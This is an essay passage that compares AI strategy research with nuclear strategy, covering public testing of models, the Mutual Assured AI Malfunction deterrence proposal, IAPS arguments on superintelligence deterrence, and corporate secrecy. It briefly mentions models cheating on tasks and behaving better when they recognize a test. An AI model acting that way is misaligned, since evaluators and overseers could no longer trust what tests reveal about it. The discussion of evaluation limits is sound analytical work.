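Anyone can test a public AI model, which gives AI strategists one great advantage over nuclear strategists such as Enthoven, who could not run even one trial of a nuclear war. If a researcher gives a model 1,000 tasks on which it could cheat and it never does, the true rate of cheating is probably below about 0.3 percent, provided the tasks are a fair sample of ordinary use.

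Public testing is a good way to learn how models behave, but it has limits. A model may behave better when it recognizes a test, and Anthropic lists this among the weaknesses of its own risk assessment. Outsiders also can't test unreleased models, and they learn little from public tests about how a company behaves, including how well it monitors the AI agents it uses internally.

Much AI strategy research also needs no secret information. Researchers publish it openly and borrow a good deal from deterrence theory. A 2025 proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction took its name from mutual assured destruction. The idea is that countries could deter one another from racing to dominance in AI by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too close. RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House published a set of essays the same year, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race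 and International Security*.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, gives arguments for and against the idea that China would act to stop the United States from gaining a decisive advantage through artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). One argument for it is that American progress would probably take months or years, long enough for China to notice and respond. One argument against it is that an unexpected breakthrough might leave China no time. Anyone can follow this reasoning, as anyone could follow Schelling's on surprise attack. But whether China would have time depends partly on how quickly research is speeding up inside a few companies, which keep much of that information private.

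Their reasons are partly commercial. Anthropic says it withholds some information because malicious people could use it, and other information, such as details of its computing power and training, because it is commercially sensitive. Commercial secrets may spread faster than military ones, because engineers change jobs and competitors reproduce each other's work. They may also be harder for historians to recover. Scholars could request documents about the Pentagon's old war plans under the Freedom of Information Act, and they eventually obtained some. The act does not apply to private companies, which can keep their records closed indefinitely or delete them.
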